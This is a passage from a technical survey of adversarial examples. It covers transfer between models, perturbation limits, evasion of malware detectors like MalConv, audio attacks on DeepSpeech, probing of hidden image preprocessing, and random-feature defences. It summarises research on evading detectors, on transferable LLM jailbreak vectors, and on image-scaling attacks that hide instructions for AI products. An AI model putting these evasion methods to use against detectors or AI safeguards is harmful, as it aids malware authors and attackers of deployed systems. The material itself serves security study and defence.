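So far the attacker has had the model's weights or a close substitute. Without them, he can train a surrogate, but it will learn different features. With hand-designed features, such a mismatch could make an attack fail. Of the 500 PDFs that Xu and colleagues altered to evade PDFrate, only two evaded Hidost, which uses different features.

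Szegedy and colleagues tested this for learned features by dividing the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the second. Then they altered test images to fool A and ran all three networks on them. The table gives the share of these images that each network got wrong.

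| Change to the images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change enlarged by more than half | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes hardly transferred to C, which was trained on different images. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes, C misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker without the target's weights or training data can partly compensate by making a larger change.

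Goodfellow and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistake. They altered images of digits to fool a deep network, then gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they output the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network's wrong answers matched the deep network's in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that most networks end up resembling a linear classifier trained on the same data, and so share its weaknesses. They say this explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all.

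Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a different explanation. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst change he is allowed to make:

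E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the minimum taken over all allowed δ, for some γ > 0.

A feature is non-robust if it helps a network classify inputs but an attacker can change it to indicate the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps, whether or not it is robust. A faint texture that people can't see may help a network recognise cats as well as ears do, but an attacker can add the texture to a picture of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

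To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they might take a picture of a dog, pick "cat" at random, alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then label it "cat". Across the whole set, the only useful link between pictures and labels lay in these small changes. A new network trained on the altered pictures achieved good accuracy on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of real cats, not just quirks of the first network.

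This would explain why an attacker doesn't need to know the target's learned features. Two networks that learn the same task from similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so a change that exploits them in one will often work on the other. The attacker's surrogate learns these features during training, so he doesn't have to identify them himself, but he still needs to know the task and have suitable training data.

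The explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights, so there is no reason to expect them to transfer to other models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

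### Attacks on the data and attacks on internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues compared data-space attacks, which change the input, with representation-space attacks, which change the numbers inside the model after some of its layers have processed the input. They hypothesized that data-space attacks can transfer between models, but that representation-space attacks cannot unless the models represent things in nearly the same way.

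They first prove this for a simple case. Suppose two models give the same output for every input, but the second model's internal features are a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input then affects both outputs equally. But suppose an attacker finds the best change to the first model's internal features and adds the same numbers to the second's. For a random rotation of H features, the effect on the second model is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. With 512 features, this is 3.5%.

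For the test on real image classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks differed only in their random starting point, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The attacker took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. Gupta and colleagues developed these changes against one, three, five or seven networks at a time and tested them on networks not used in the search. The limit on the change to any one value ranged from 0.25 to 1.0.

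Changes to the pictures worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Changes to internal features worked just as well on the networks used to develop them but mostly failed on the others. Those made after the first layer transferred best, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much. Attacking more networks at once made no clear difference. The test was narrow because all ten networks shared a design and training data. The limits on the changes were also loose, since a limit of 1.0 on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 would allow any picture.

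Language models gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues studied jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce material its developers trained it to refuse. They optimized 80 vectors that enter a model directly in place of words, and these rarely worked on other models. The vectors did often work between 13 closely related versions of one Llama model, whose internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for models developed independently. Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation that the attacks were unstable even on the models they were made for.

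Models that take both pictures and text fit the hypothesis less neatly. A text jailbreak made against two of these models succeeded on the 14 others at rates from 0% to 100%. But two earlier studies found that picture jailbreaks don't transfer between such models, even though a picture is raw input. Gupta and colleagues explain that each model has its own component that converts pictures into a form its language model can use, so a picture acts more like a change to the internal representation. This may be right, but it means "data" is no longer simply what the attacker submits. Whether an attack on pixels transfers then depends on how similarly the models process them.

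The study suggests that attackers of ordinary image classifiers don't need to know the learned features, and that even an attacker who knew one network's internal features exactly, and could set them, would gain little against another network. Pixels are more useful to the attacker because they represent the same thing in both networks' inputs.

### Limiting the size of the change

An attacker who can choose any picture can easily get the label he wants by submitting a real picture of that class. The question is only interesting if the altered picture must still show what it showed before. Researchers needed a way to check this without asking a person each time, so they used the distance between the altered picture and the original.

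There are several ways to measure it. If an attacker changes three pixel values by 3, −4 and 0, the L1 norm adds up the sizes and gives 7, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance of 5, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change, 4. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change δ whose norm stays under a fixed limit. With the L∞ norm, the attacker may use any δ for which

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

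Biggio and colleagues had already set a maximum distance d_max in 2013, but it represented the attacker's effort or costs. They wrote that the right measure depends on the application, and for PDFs they used the number of keywords the attacker could add. Grosse and colleagues also counted added features, because each feature could change only by exactly 1, so an L∞ limit would have been meaningless.

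For images, the limit on the size of a change, ε, came to represent what a person couldn't notice, or even what the file couldn't store. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that an 8-bit image discards any detail smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output shouldn't depend on changes below that size, even if they affect every pixel. This is a convincing argument for a very small ε, but it doesn't justify the 0.25 they used for digits. They had to justify that value on the grounds that people could still read the digits.

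The limit makes attacks on images much simpler to study. For pixels, a small enough ε satisfies three of the four constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues list. Many studies avoid the fourth, robustness to preprocessing, by giving the altered numbers directly to the model. Researchers can then compare classifiers by the share of test images each still classifies correctly under the worst change an attacker can find within ε.

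Gilmer and colleagues objected in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers are rarely limited to small changes. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, mirror it, add a border or choose a different picture with the same content. The people who receive it usually haven't seen the original, so they can't notice how much it has changed. The same is true of the spammer with the cruise email, since nobody compares his final message with his first draft.

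Distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Moving a black-and-white drawing one pixel to the left can change the values along its edges by the full 255 steps, although the drawing looks the same. The limit also gives the attacker too much freedom in some ways. Someone who wants to fool a security camera may be able to change his clothes, but he can't set the camera's pixel values one by one.

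The main defense of the limit is that it defines a measurable test that anyone can repeat, whether or not attackers respect it. Two laboratories can attack the same classifier with the same ε and compare results, which would be difficult if the rule were that the picture must "look the same". If a classifier fails the test with a change of one step per pixel, an attacker who can also crop or rotate the picture will do at least as well.

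A classifier that withstands every change within ε isn't necessarily secure. It may still fail when someone crops the picture, because cropping usually changes many pixel values by more than ε. The limits Ω had the same weakness for malware. The reply therefore justifies using the limit only to find weak classifiers and to measure progress against one kind of change.

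## Raw data that still has a format or a hidden processing step

Step 4 of the argument about raw data, that φ is trivial and known to everyone when a model takes raw input, holds for a photograph whose pixel values go straight into a network. It is less clear for other data that people call raw. A program file has to follow a strict format or it won't run. A speech recogniser often converts a recording into sound features before passing it to its network. An online image service usually crops, shrinks or compresses an uploaded picture, and the user may not know how.

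### How a network reads a program file

A program file is a list of bytes, each a whole number from 0 to 255, like a colour value. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) presented MalConv, a neural network that classifies a Windows program as malicious or harmless from these bytes alone. Raff and colleagues wanted to avoid hand-designed features because malware often breaks the rules of the file format, which makes it hard to write software that extracts features reliably. Malware authors also keep changing their programs, so someone has to keep updating that software.

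MalConv reads roughly the first two million bytes of a file. A lookup table first replaces each byte with eight numbers. The network then applies 128 filters to each 500-byte block. Each filter is a learned pattern that gives a stronger response the better a block matches it. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file, and its last layers turn these 128 values into a probability that the program is malware. Raff and colleagues chose to ignore position because the parts of a Windows program can appear in almost any order.

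MalConv needs the lookup table because byte values are labels, not amounts. A pixel with value 121 is slightly brighter than one with value 120, but the difference between bytes 120 and 121 doesn't measure anything. In text, they stand for "x" and "y". In the machine code of most PCs, they can be opposite instructions, one to jump to another part of the program if the last result was negative and one to jump if it wasn't. Feeding the values 0 to 255 straight into the network would have represented such bytes as similar. During training, MalConv instead learns eight numbers to represent each byte.

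This table blocks the direct gradient step that works on pixels. An attacker can use the gradient to find out how the eight numbers should change. But the table has only one row for each possible byte, and the eight numbers he wants will almost never match a row. He also can't calculate a gradient for the byte itself, because there is no row for a byte of 120.3. Rounding a pixel value moves it by half a step at most, whereas the closest suitable byte may have a row far from the numbers he wants.

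Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) got around this in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*. Their attack calculates the gradient for the eight numbers, then picks a real byte whose row lies in roughly that direction. This is only a rule of thumb, because the gradient may change over such a large jump.

By the definition of φ used so far, the lookup table belongs to g, because training sets its values. MalConv's φ only reads the bytes, truncates long files and pads short ones, so it is about as trivial as step 4 requires. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the table as a non-differentiable feature map. Under either definition, the attacker knows exactly how the file becomes the network's input but lacks a gradient for the bytes he has to change.

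Text reaches a language model in a similar way. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed list, such as common words and parts of words, and replaces each piece with its number on the list. The model then looks up a vector for each number. The tokenizer is therefore a fixed feature map, even though the user types ordinary text. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) concludes that gradient-based attacks on images don't apply to text because text is discrete, so attackers must change whole characters, words or sentences. However, the attack on MalConv suggests that a gradient can still help an attacker choose between discrete options.

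### Changing bytes without breaking the program

A Windows program begins with headers that list where in the file the code and data are. If an attacker inserts a byte in the middle, everything after it moves, and Windows reads from the wrong places unless the attacker also corrects the headers. Changing a byte of code may make the program behave differently or crash.

An attacker who has chosen a list of bytes already has the file, so he doesn't face the inverse feature-mapping problem that attackers of PDFrate faced. But most lists of bytes don't run as programs, whereas almost any list of pixel values is a picture.

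However, Windows doesn't use every byte of a program file. Kolosnjaji and colleagues added bytes only at the end, where they don't affect how the program runs. They added up to 10,000 bytes to each of 200 malicious files, or about 1% of the network's input. At that limit, 60% of the files evaded detection. Adding random bytes had little effect, so the attack worked because it used the gradient to choose the bytes.

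Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked their own copy of MalConv, which they had trained on about half of a collection of 13,195 files, while Raff and colleagues had used 400,000 for their main experiments. The copy also read only one million bytes of each file. Kolosnjaji and colleagues say both differences may have made it easier to evade. However, the end of the file was a poor place to attack, because the average gradient was much larger near the beginning, where every file has content. Changing those early bytes safely is harder.

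Demetrio and colleagues looked for more places to make changes. Windows programs still carry a header for DOS, an operating system from the 1980s, and modern Windows uses only two values in it. Their attacks use the unused space in this header or make new room inside the file. The changes are designed to preserve the program's behaviour, so the attacks don't need a sandbox to check each result. Changing about 2% of the input bytes was enough to evade most of the detectors they tested.

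All of the attacks worked well against MalConv, but only those that moved content within the file worked well against a second byte-reading network, by Coull and colleagues. Demetrio and colleagues think this is because the second network preserves information about which learned features lie near each other, while MalConv discards it. Training the second network on more than ten times as many files didn't seem to make it more robust.

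### The same edits against hand-designed features

These results show that attackers can evade byte-reading networks, but not whether detectors with hand-designed features would have resisted attack better. In *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020) tested the same edits to malware against MalConv, a byte-reading network, and a set of decision trees that used 2,381 hand-designed features. These features included the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the text in the file, details in its headers and the functions it imports from other software.

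The attacker took content from harmless programs and added it to malware, either at the end of the file or as new sections (the named blocks that make up a Windows program). The malware never runs this content. A genetic search chose what to add by querying the detector, with a penalty for larger additions. The table shows the share of malware each detector still caught after a search that used its scores from about 500 queries.

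| Edit | Penalty on size | Hand-designed features | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95% | 69% |
| Content at the end | weak | 28% | 6% |
| Content at the end | medium | 33% | 6% |
| Content at the end | strong | 52% | 63% |
| New sections | weak | 14% | 4% |
| New sections | medium | 22% | 10% |
| New sections | strong | 57% | 39% |

The detector with hand-designed features caught more of the altered malware in five of the six attacks. But it also caught far more before the attack, so part of its lead doesn't come from robustness. Dividing each figure by the detector's original detection rate gives a fairer comparison. With a weak penalty and content added at the end of the file, the detector with hand-designed features kept about 29% of its original detections and MalConv kept about 9%. With a strong penalty and content added in new sections, they kept about 60% and 57% respectively.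 These percentages are approximate because the original rates come from 15,000 malicious files and the attacks used a random 500 of them.

MalConv did better only when the attacker added content at the end of the file under a strong penalty on file size. This is little evidence that it resists a determined attacker, because a strong enough penalty makes the search favor small files over evasion. When the attacker saw only labels and used 500 queries, the classifier with hand-designed features again did better. It caught 30% of the files with content added at the end, compared with 5% for MalConv, and 21% of those with new sections, compared with 4%.

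The difference probably comes from what the edits leave unchanged. Adding content at the end of a file changes its size, byte counts and text, but not its headers or list of imported functions, which the decision trees can still use. Adding new sections also changes the features that describe sections, and Demetrio and colleagues give this as the reason new sections worked better against the decision trees.

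MalConv has no separate measurements of this kind. It keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever in the file it occurs, so material at the end of a file counts as much as material in the code. Adding content at the end can't weaken a filter's response to the malicious part, but it can strengthen the responses that make MalConv more likely to classify the program as benign. *Adversarial EXEmples* likewise suggests that MalConv is weak because the position of added bytes doesn't matter as long as the network responds to them strongly enough.

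A much larger comparison supports this. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and attacked them with file changes ranging from a few bytes to several megabytes. They conclude that detectors with hand-designed features were better on almost every measure, including resistance to attack. Most of the deep networks were accurate when first deployed but lost accuracy over time or failed after small changes.

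Ponte and colleagues measure the strength of an attack by the number of bytes it inserts or replaces. This makes the detectors easy to compare, but the byte count is a rough guide to the attacker's effort, because adding a megabyte at the end of a program can be much easier than changing ten bytes of its code.

*Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that simple methods easily evade both MalConv and a detector with hand-designed features similar to those above. Adding content from harmless programs is enough to fool MalConv, which reads raw bytes. To evade both detectors, an attacker must also build a new program file around the malware.

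The kind of edit also affects which type of detector looks stronger, so testing only one kind can give a misleading comparison. MalGuise, the attack by Ling and colleagues on control-flow graphs, at first worked far better against graph-based detectors than against MalConv. Adding content to the end of a file works better against MalConv, because it doesn't change the graph of the program's code.

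The choice of features also matters. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, eight attacks on 200 malicious programs always succeeded against a model that used a large standard set of features and classified each program by its most similar known examples. The same type of model had a robustness of 93.5% when it used a different, hand-picked set. The large set gives the detector more information but also gives the attacker more fragile features to exploit.

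Most of the detailed evidence about byte-reading detectors concerns MalConv, which is now an old design. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) describes a move from networks of this kind to transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer can use the order and position of bytes, so MalConv's weakness may not carry over. A transformer would still have to turn byte values into vectors, and the attacker would still have to keep the program working.

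### Following the gradient through sound features

In speech recognition, an attacker can change a recording almost as freely as a photograph, but many recognisers process the recording before passing it to the network. The speech-to-text system DeepSpeech starts from a waveform of 16,000 numbers per second. It divides this into 50 short frames per second and calculates how much of the sound in each frame lies at different pitches. People designed this calculation, the Mel-frequency cepstrum, before anyone trained the network, so DeepSpeech uses hand-designed features even though it is a deep network.

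*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that these features were an obstacle for earlier attackers. Hidden voice commands could make a recogniser transcribe a chosen phrase, but the attackers had to create new sounds one frame at a time and could not disguise a command as an existing recording. They faced a form of the inverse feature-mapping problem, because they needed a sound that would produce the features of the command.

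Carlini and Wagner didn't try to invert the features. They treated the feature calculation as one more layer of the network and followed the gradient back through it. If z is the recording, x = φ(z) the sound features and J the error in producing the attacker's phrase, the chain rule gives

∇_z J = (∂φ/∂z)ᵀ · ∇ₓJ.

The term on the right, ∇ₓJ, is the ordinary input gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the features. The matrix ∂φ/∂z contains the rate at which each feature changes with each number in the waveform. Multiplying the two gives the direction in which to change the recording. Chen and colleagues had to estimate such rates for hand-designed image features, but Carlini and Wagner could calculate them exactly because they knew φ and it was differentiable.

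Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech and chose ten wrong phrases for each at random. In every case, their attack made DeepSpeech produce the whole phrase without a misspelling. On average, the change was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its largest value was about 3% of the recording's largest. They compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, or produce no text when someone was speaking.

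The features did make the attack harder. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase incorrectly but couldn't make it produce a particular transcription. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the sound features and the many steps of the network, which together make the output far from linear. Their attack took up to 5,000 small steps and about an hour per recording on one graphics card, or a few minutes each when they processed ten at once.

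The attacker knew everything about DeepSpeech, including its weights, so the attack doesn't show what someone could do without knowing the sound features. The altered recordings also stopped working when Carlini and Wagner played them through a speaker and recorded them again, so at the time they posed little threat to home voice assistants.

Compression was less of a problem, even though the gradient can't pass through it in the usual way. Carlini and Wagner made a recording that still worked after conversion to MP3 by calculating the gradient as if the conversion changed nothing. Each step was probably slightly wrong, but the errors averaged out enough for the attack to succeed. The change to the audio had to be about 15 decibels louder than without compression, which is five to six times the amplitude.

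A known, differentiable feature map therefore gives little protection, even if it is complex and designed by people. In the speech attack, the attacker could compute and differentiate the feature map φ, so he did not need the network to take raw sound. Word counts are different because they have no useful gradient.

### Pictures that change on the way to the network

Image classifiers usually accept pictures of only one size, so an online service has to crop or resize uploads, and it may also compress them. These steps are part of φ because they happen before the trained model runs. An attacker who knows that the service classifies pictures may still not know which pixels reach the network.

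*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measures how much this ignorance hinders an attacker who sees only the label that the service returns. The attacker decides on each step by testing many slightly different pictures. Two of these pictures may become identical once the service has resized them, in which case the label can't change and the attacker has wasted a query.

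The attacker also wastes part of the change he makes. Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping about one pixel in 21 and dropping the rest. If he changes all the pixels by similar amounts, about 95% of his changes never reach the network. The straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels, so his change should be about √21, or 4.6, times larger than necessary.

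The experiments fit this estimate closely. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a standard network trained on ImageNet and measured the average size of the change needed to cause a wrong label, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives results for HopSkipJump, an existing attack, and for versions of it that account for the processing.

| Processing before the network | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
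|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping some pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, bilinear averaging | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Reduce each value to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

An attacker who ignored the processing had to change the picture up to seven times as much. The table measures the size of the change, not the attack's success rate, but a larger change is easier to see and may exceed the attacker's own limit.

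Extra queries didn't make up for not knowing the processing. In tests of a related attack, the size of the change levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the attacker who ignored the processing still needed a larger change than the one who knew it. Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the processing right matters more than using a better attack.

An attacker who knows how the service resizes pictures can avoid the problem. He shrinks his own picture first, attacks the small version and then looks for a large picture that shrinks to the result. The last step is an inverse feature-mapping problem, but an easy one. Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of pixels in the large one, so φ(z) = Mz for some matrix M. If x′ is the small picture he wants, the smallest change to z that produces it is

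δ = M⁺(x′ − Mz),

where M⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute for an inverse when many inputs give the same output. Many large pictures shrink to the same small one, but unlike the spammer, this attacker has a simple rule for choosing among them, since he wants the one closest to his original. The formula ignores the need to round pixel values and keep them within their range.

It doesn't work for JPEG compression or for reducing values to 4 bits, because both involve rounding. For these steps, Sitawarin and colleagues kept working on the full picture but steered the queries towards changes that would survive the processing. The attacker then needed a smaller change than with no processing at all. Rounding may be the reason, since it can enlarge a small change when a value is close to a rounding threshold.

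Knowing the processing didn't always help this much. With one newer compression method that uses a neural network, taking the compression into account reduced the average change needed only from 25.1 to 15.8, still more than four times the 3.6 needed with no processing.

### Working out the hidden step

The attacker can often find out how a service processes pictures by guessing and checking, much as Liang and colleagues did with the hidden features of Google's phishing filter. Sitawarin and colleagues first use about 40 queries to find two pictures that get different labels but differ by only one brightness step in one pixel. Both pictures are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change that reaches the network is likely to alter at least one of the labels.

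Suppose the attacker guesses that the service keeps only the central 224 pixels of a picture 256 pixels wide. He recolours the border of both pictures and submits them again. If he is right, the network receives the same input as before and the labels stay the same. If the service keeps part of the border, the new colours reach the network and a label will probably change. The labels could stay the same even then, so he repeats the test with other colours until he is confident.

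A guess also passes if the real border is wider than the attacker thought, so he can search quickly by trying a wider border whenever the labels stay the same and a narrower one whenever a label changes. Resizing has no such shortcut, so he has to test the possible sizes and methods one after another.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models that people had made available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. They chose ten at random for each experiment and counted the queries needed to identify the processing:

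| What the attacker has to find | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Size of a central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |
| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| A resizing that at least two models use | 49 |

The last two rows show that knowing a little about φ, namely which sizes engineers normally choose, cuts the number of queries by more than 90%. Even 632 queries are few compared with the thousands that a label-only attack may use on one picture, and the attacker has to identify the processing only once.

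With this method, the attacker can only confirm a processing step that is on his list. If a service used an unusual step of its own, he could rule out all the common ones without learning what it did. So step 4 can fail for pictures too, because a simple φ isn't always a known one. But if the service uses ordinary resizing, cropping or compression, an attacker who can query it can usually work out which one it uses with little effort.

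An attacker can also target the resizing step itself. In an image-scaling attack, he changes a large picture so that it looks like something quite different after the service shrinks it. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that even an accurate classifier will then label the two versions differently, and it will be right about the small picture it receives. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) combines this with an ordinary label-only attack to exploit the resizing and the network together. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated image-scaling attacks on commercial AI products, using pictures that revealed hidden instructions to the model only after the product shrank them.

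## Defending by hiding features or choosing ones that are costly to change

The designer of a spam filter or malware detector chooses the measurements that the model receives, so he can both keep them secret and pick ones that are hard for an attacker to change. Someone who feeds pixels straight into a network can do neither. An online image service that shrinks or compresses uploads hides a much smaller part of φ, usually unintentionally, and an attacker can often find out what it does with a few hundred queries.

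### A random selection of features as a secret

In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen and colleagues defended the kind of detector that they had earlier shown how to evade. It detects edited photographs using SPAM features, which are statistics about neighbouring pixels. The defender picks k of the 686 features at random, trains a support vector machine on them and keeps the selection secret. The attacker knows the full set of features, the training photographs and the type of model, but can't query the detector. He therefore trains his own detector on all 686 features, alters a photograph to fool it, and hopes that the photograph will also fool the defender's detector.

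Chen and colleagues first calculated what to expect in a simplified model. Suppose all n features are independent and equally informative, and let z be the distance from a typical edited photograph to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. A larger z means fewer mistakes. For a detector that uses k features, the distance is

z · √(k/n) before the attack, and

z · (1 − α) / √(n/k + α² − 2α) after it,

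where α is the strength of the attack. With α = 1, the attacker moves a photograph exactly to the full detector's boundary, and with α = 2 he moves it equally far past. A negative distance means that the detector misses more than half of the attacked photographs.

With 300 features and z = 4, the full detector makes almost no mistakes before an attack and misses nearly everything after an attack with α = 1.2. A detector that uses 30 of the features misses about 60% of the attacked photographs, but it also misses 10% of the unattacked ones. If the attacker raises α to 2, the smaller detector misses 90% of the attacked photographs. In this model, the defence makes the detector much less accurate on unattacked photographs, and an attacker can overcome most of the defence by making a larger change.

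Real features overlap, which helps the defender. When two features measure nearly the same thing, the best weight for one depends on whether the detector also uses the other. If the defender drops most of the features, the best weights for the rest change, so an attack calculated for the full set pushes the input in the wrong direction, and pushing it further achieves little.

The experiments agreed with this more favourable prediction. Without the defence, the attack on pixel values had always succeeded. With 20 random features, detectors of contrast adjustment missed 36% to 55% of attacked photographs, and detectors of median filtering missed 29% to 59%, depending on the strength of the attack. On unattacked photographs, they missed 1.3% and 0% respectively and raised almost no false alarms. Chen and colleagues summarise the attacker's success as less than 40%, but this fits only the lower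 end of each range.

### The same defence with learned features

Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, applied the idea to deep networks. They took 1,728 learned features from one network trained to detect edited images and 3,200 from another. They then trained new classifiers on random subsets of these features, using 50 different subsets of each size. The attacker targeted the original network and didn't know about the defence.

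The table gives some of the results for new classifiers built like the last layers of the original network. The attacks are the sign method applied repeatedly, the search by Szegedy and colleagues, and PGD, which also takes sign steps but limits the total change to each pixel.

| Network and edit | Attack | Attacked images caught, all features | Attacked images caught, 30 features | Accuracy without attack, all features | Accuracy without attack, 30 features |
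|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, resizing | sign steps | 0.6% | 43.4% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| First, local contrast | Szegedy search | 35.1% | 64.7% | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Second, median filtering | sign steps | 13.7% | 30.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Second, local contrast | sign steps | 34.0% | 76.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| Second, resizing | PGD | 89.8% | 81.8% | 100% | 92.7% |

In the first four rows, using only 30 features helped a lot against attack and lowered accuracy by at most four points. In the last row, it made the detector worse with and without an attack. The attack there had mostly failed to transfer even to a classifier that used all the features, so retraining the last layers was enough of a defence by itself.

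The attacker in this experiment still knows φ, because the networks read pixels. The defender is hiding part of g, which is similar to keeping the weights secret. Barni and colleagues left for future work the harder test in which the attacker knows about the random selection and designs his attack around it.

### Using disagreement to detect an attack

Random features can also help when the defender doesn't rely on keeping them secret. Each tree in PDFrate's random forest learns from a random sample of files and considers random features at each branch. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". Smutz and Stavrou (2017), in *When a Tree Falls*, a paper they first presented in 2016, noticed that nearly all the trees agree on ordinary files but often disagree on files altered to evade detection. They measured agreement as

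A = 2 · |v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of votes for "malicious". If A is below 0.5, which means that v is between 25% and 75%, the detector returns "uncertain". A file that an attacker has brought down to a score of 33% has A = 0.34, so it no longer passes as harmless.

Smutz and Stavrou repeated the attacks of Šrndić and Laskov, using 100 malicious files for each attack. The best-informed attacker knew the features, the training data and the type of classifier, and imitated harmless files. Of this attacker's files, 95 scored below the usual threshold of 50%, but only 33 scored low enough to count as harmless under the new rule. Attackers who knew less got between 2 and 10 files through.

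The drawback is that someone has to check the uncertain files. Among almost 100,000 harmless documents from a real network, 1.6% were uncertain when PDFrate used a public training set, and 0.5% when it used a larger, unpublished one.

The method can't detect anything that φ leaves out. In one attack, the attacker hid a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a harmless one. The website version of PDFrate didn't decompress that part, so it rated 93 of 100 such files harmless when trained on the public training set and 81 when trained on the other set. The trees agreed because their input features contained no evidence of the hidden file.

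Smutz and Stavrou also built groups of 100 support vector machines to find out what makes disagreement useful. They tested the groups on files from two versions of a gradient attack that had completely fooled a single machine. When each machine used a random 10% of the features, the group rated 99 of 100 files from one version and 92 from the other as malicious or uncertain. When each machine instead used all the features but trained on a random sample of the data, the group caught none of the files.

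The results depended heavily on the share of features used. With 12.5% instead of 10%, the group caught only 5 and 1 of the files. With 5%, it caught almost all of them but correctly cleared only 2 of 100 harmless files. A defender would need examples of the attack to find the right setting. The attacker had also targeted a single machine, so the test doesn't show how well the group would resist an attack on all 100. Smutz and Stavrou accept that new attacks on such groups might be found.

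### Kerckhoffs's principle and the secret selection

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can steal a design or work it out, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Chrome's phishing filter illustrates the risk, since Liang and colleagues recovered most of its hidden features.

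A defender who selects features at random can make the design public, including the 686 features, the type of model and the training data, and keep only the selection secret. If the selection leaks, he can draw another and retrain the model. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe the selection as a kind of secret key.

The number of possible selections is large enough for a secret key, but it is a poor measure of the detector's security. There are about 1.7 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 20 features from 686, roughly the number of keys that 127 bits can represent. An attacker who doesn't know a good cryptographic key learns nothing from the encrypted message, whereas the attacker in the image experiment succeeded between 29% and 59% of the time without knowing which features were selected.

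An attacker who knows about the defence can also guess which features it selected. Chen and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained detectors on 50 or 100 random selections of features and attacked their average output. This worked about as well as attacking the full detector, and less well for median filtering, and they take this as support for the defence. But the attack worked better with 100 guessed selections than with 50. They also tested it only on feature vectors, and not on features rescaled to have equal spread, where the defence had otherwise been strongest.

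Changing the key regularly may even help a patient attacker. An attacker with an independent 40% chance against each new selection would have a 92% chance of getting past at least one of five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the defence may deter attackers who must be sure of success, a much smaller group than spammers or malware authors.

Queries are a more serious problem, and Chen and colleagues exclude them by assumption. An attacker who uses the detector's responses to guide a search doesn't need to identify its secret features. Drawing a new selection of features for each submission would make the responses less reliable, but the attacker could average them, as Lowd and Meek's spammer does. The "uncertain" rating should at least make the search harder, as stricter settings did for EvadeHC. Smutz and Stavrou suggest hiding the exact scores, but EvadeHC never used them.

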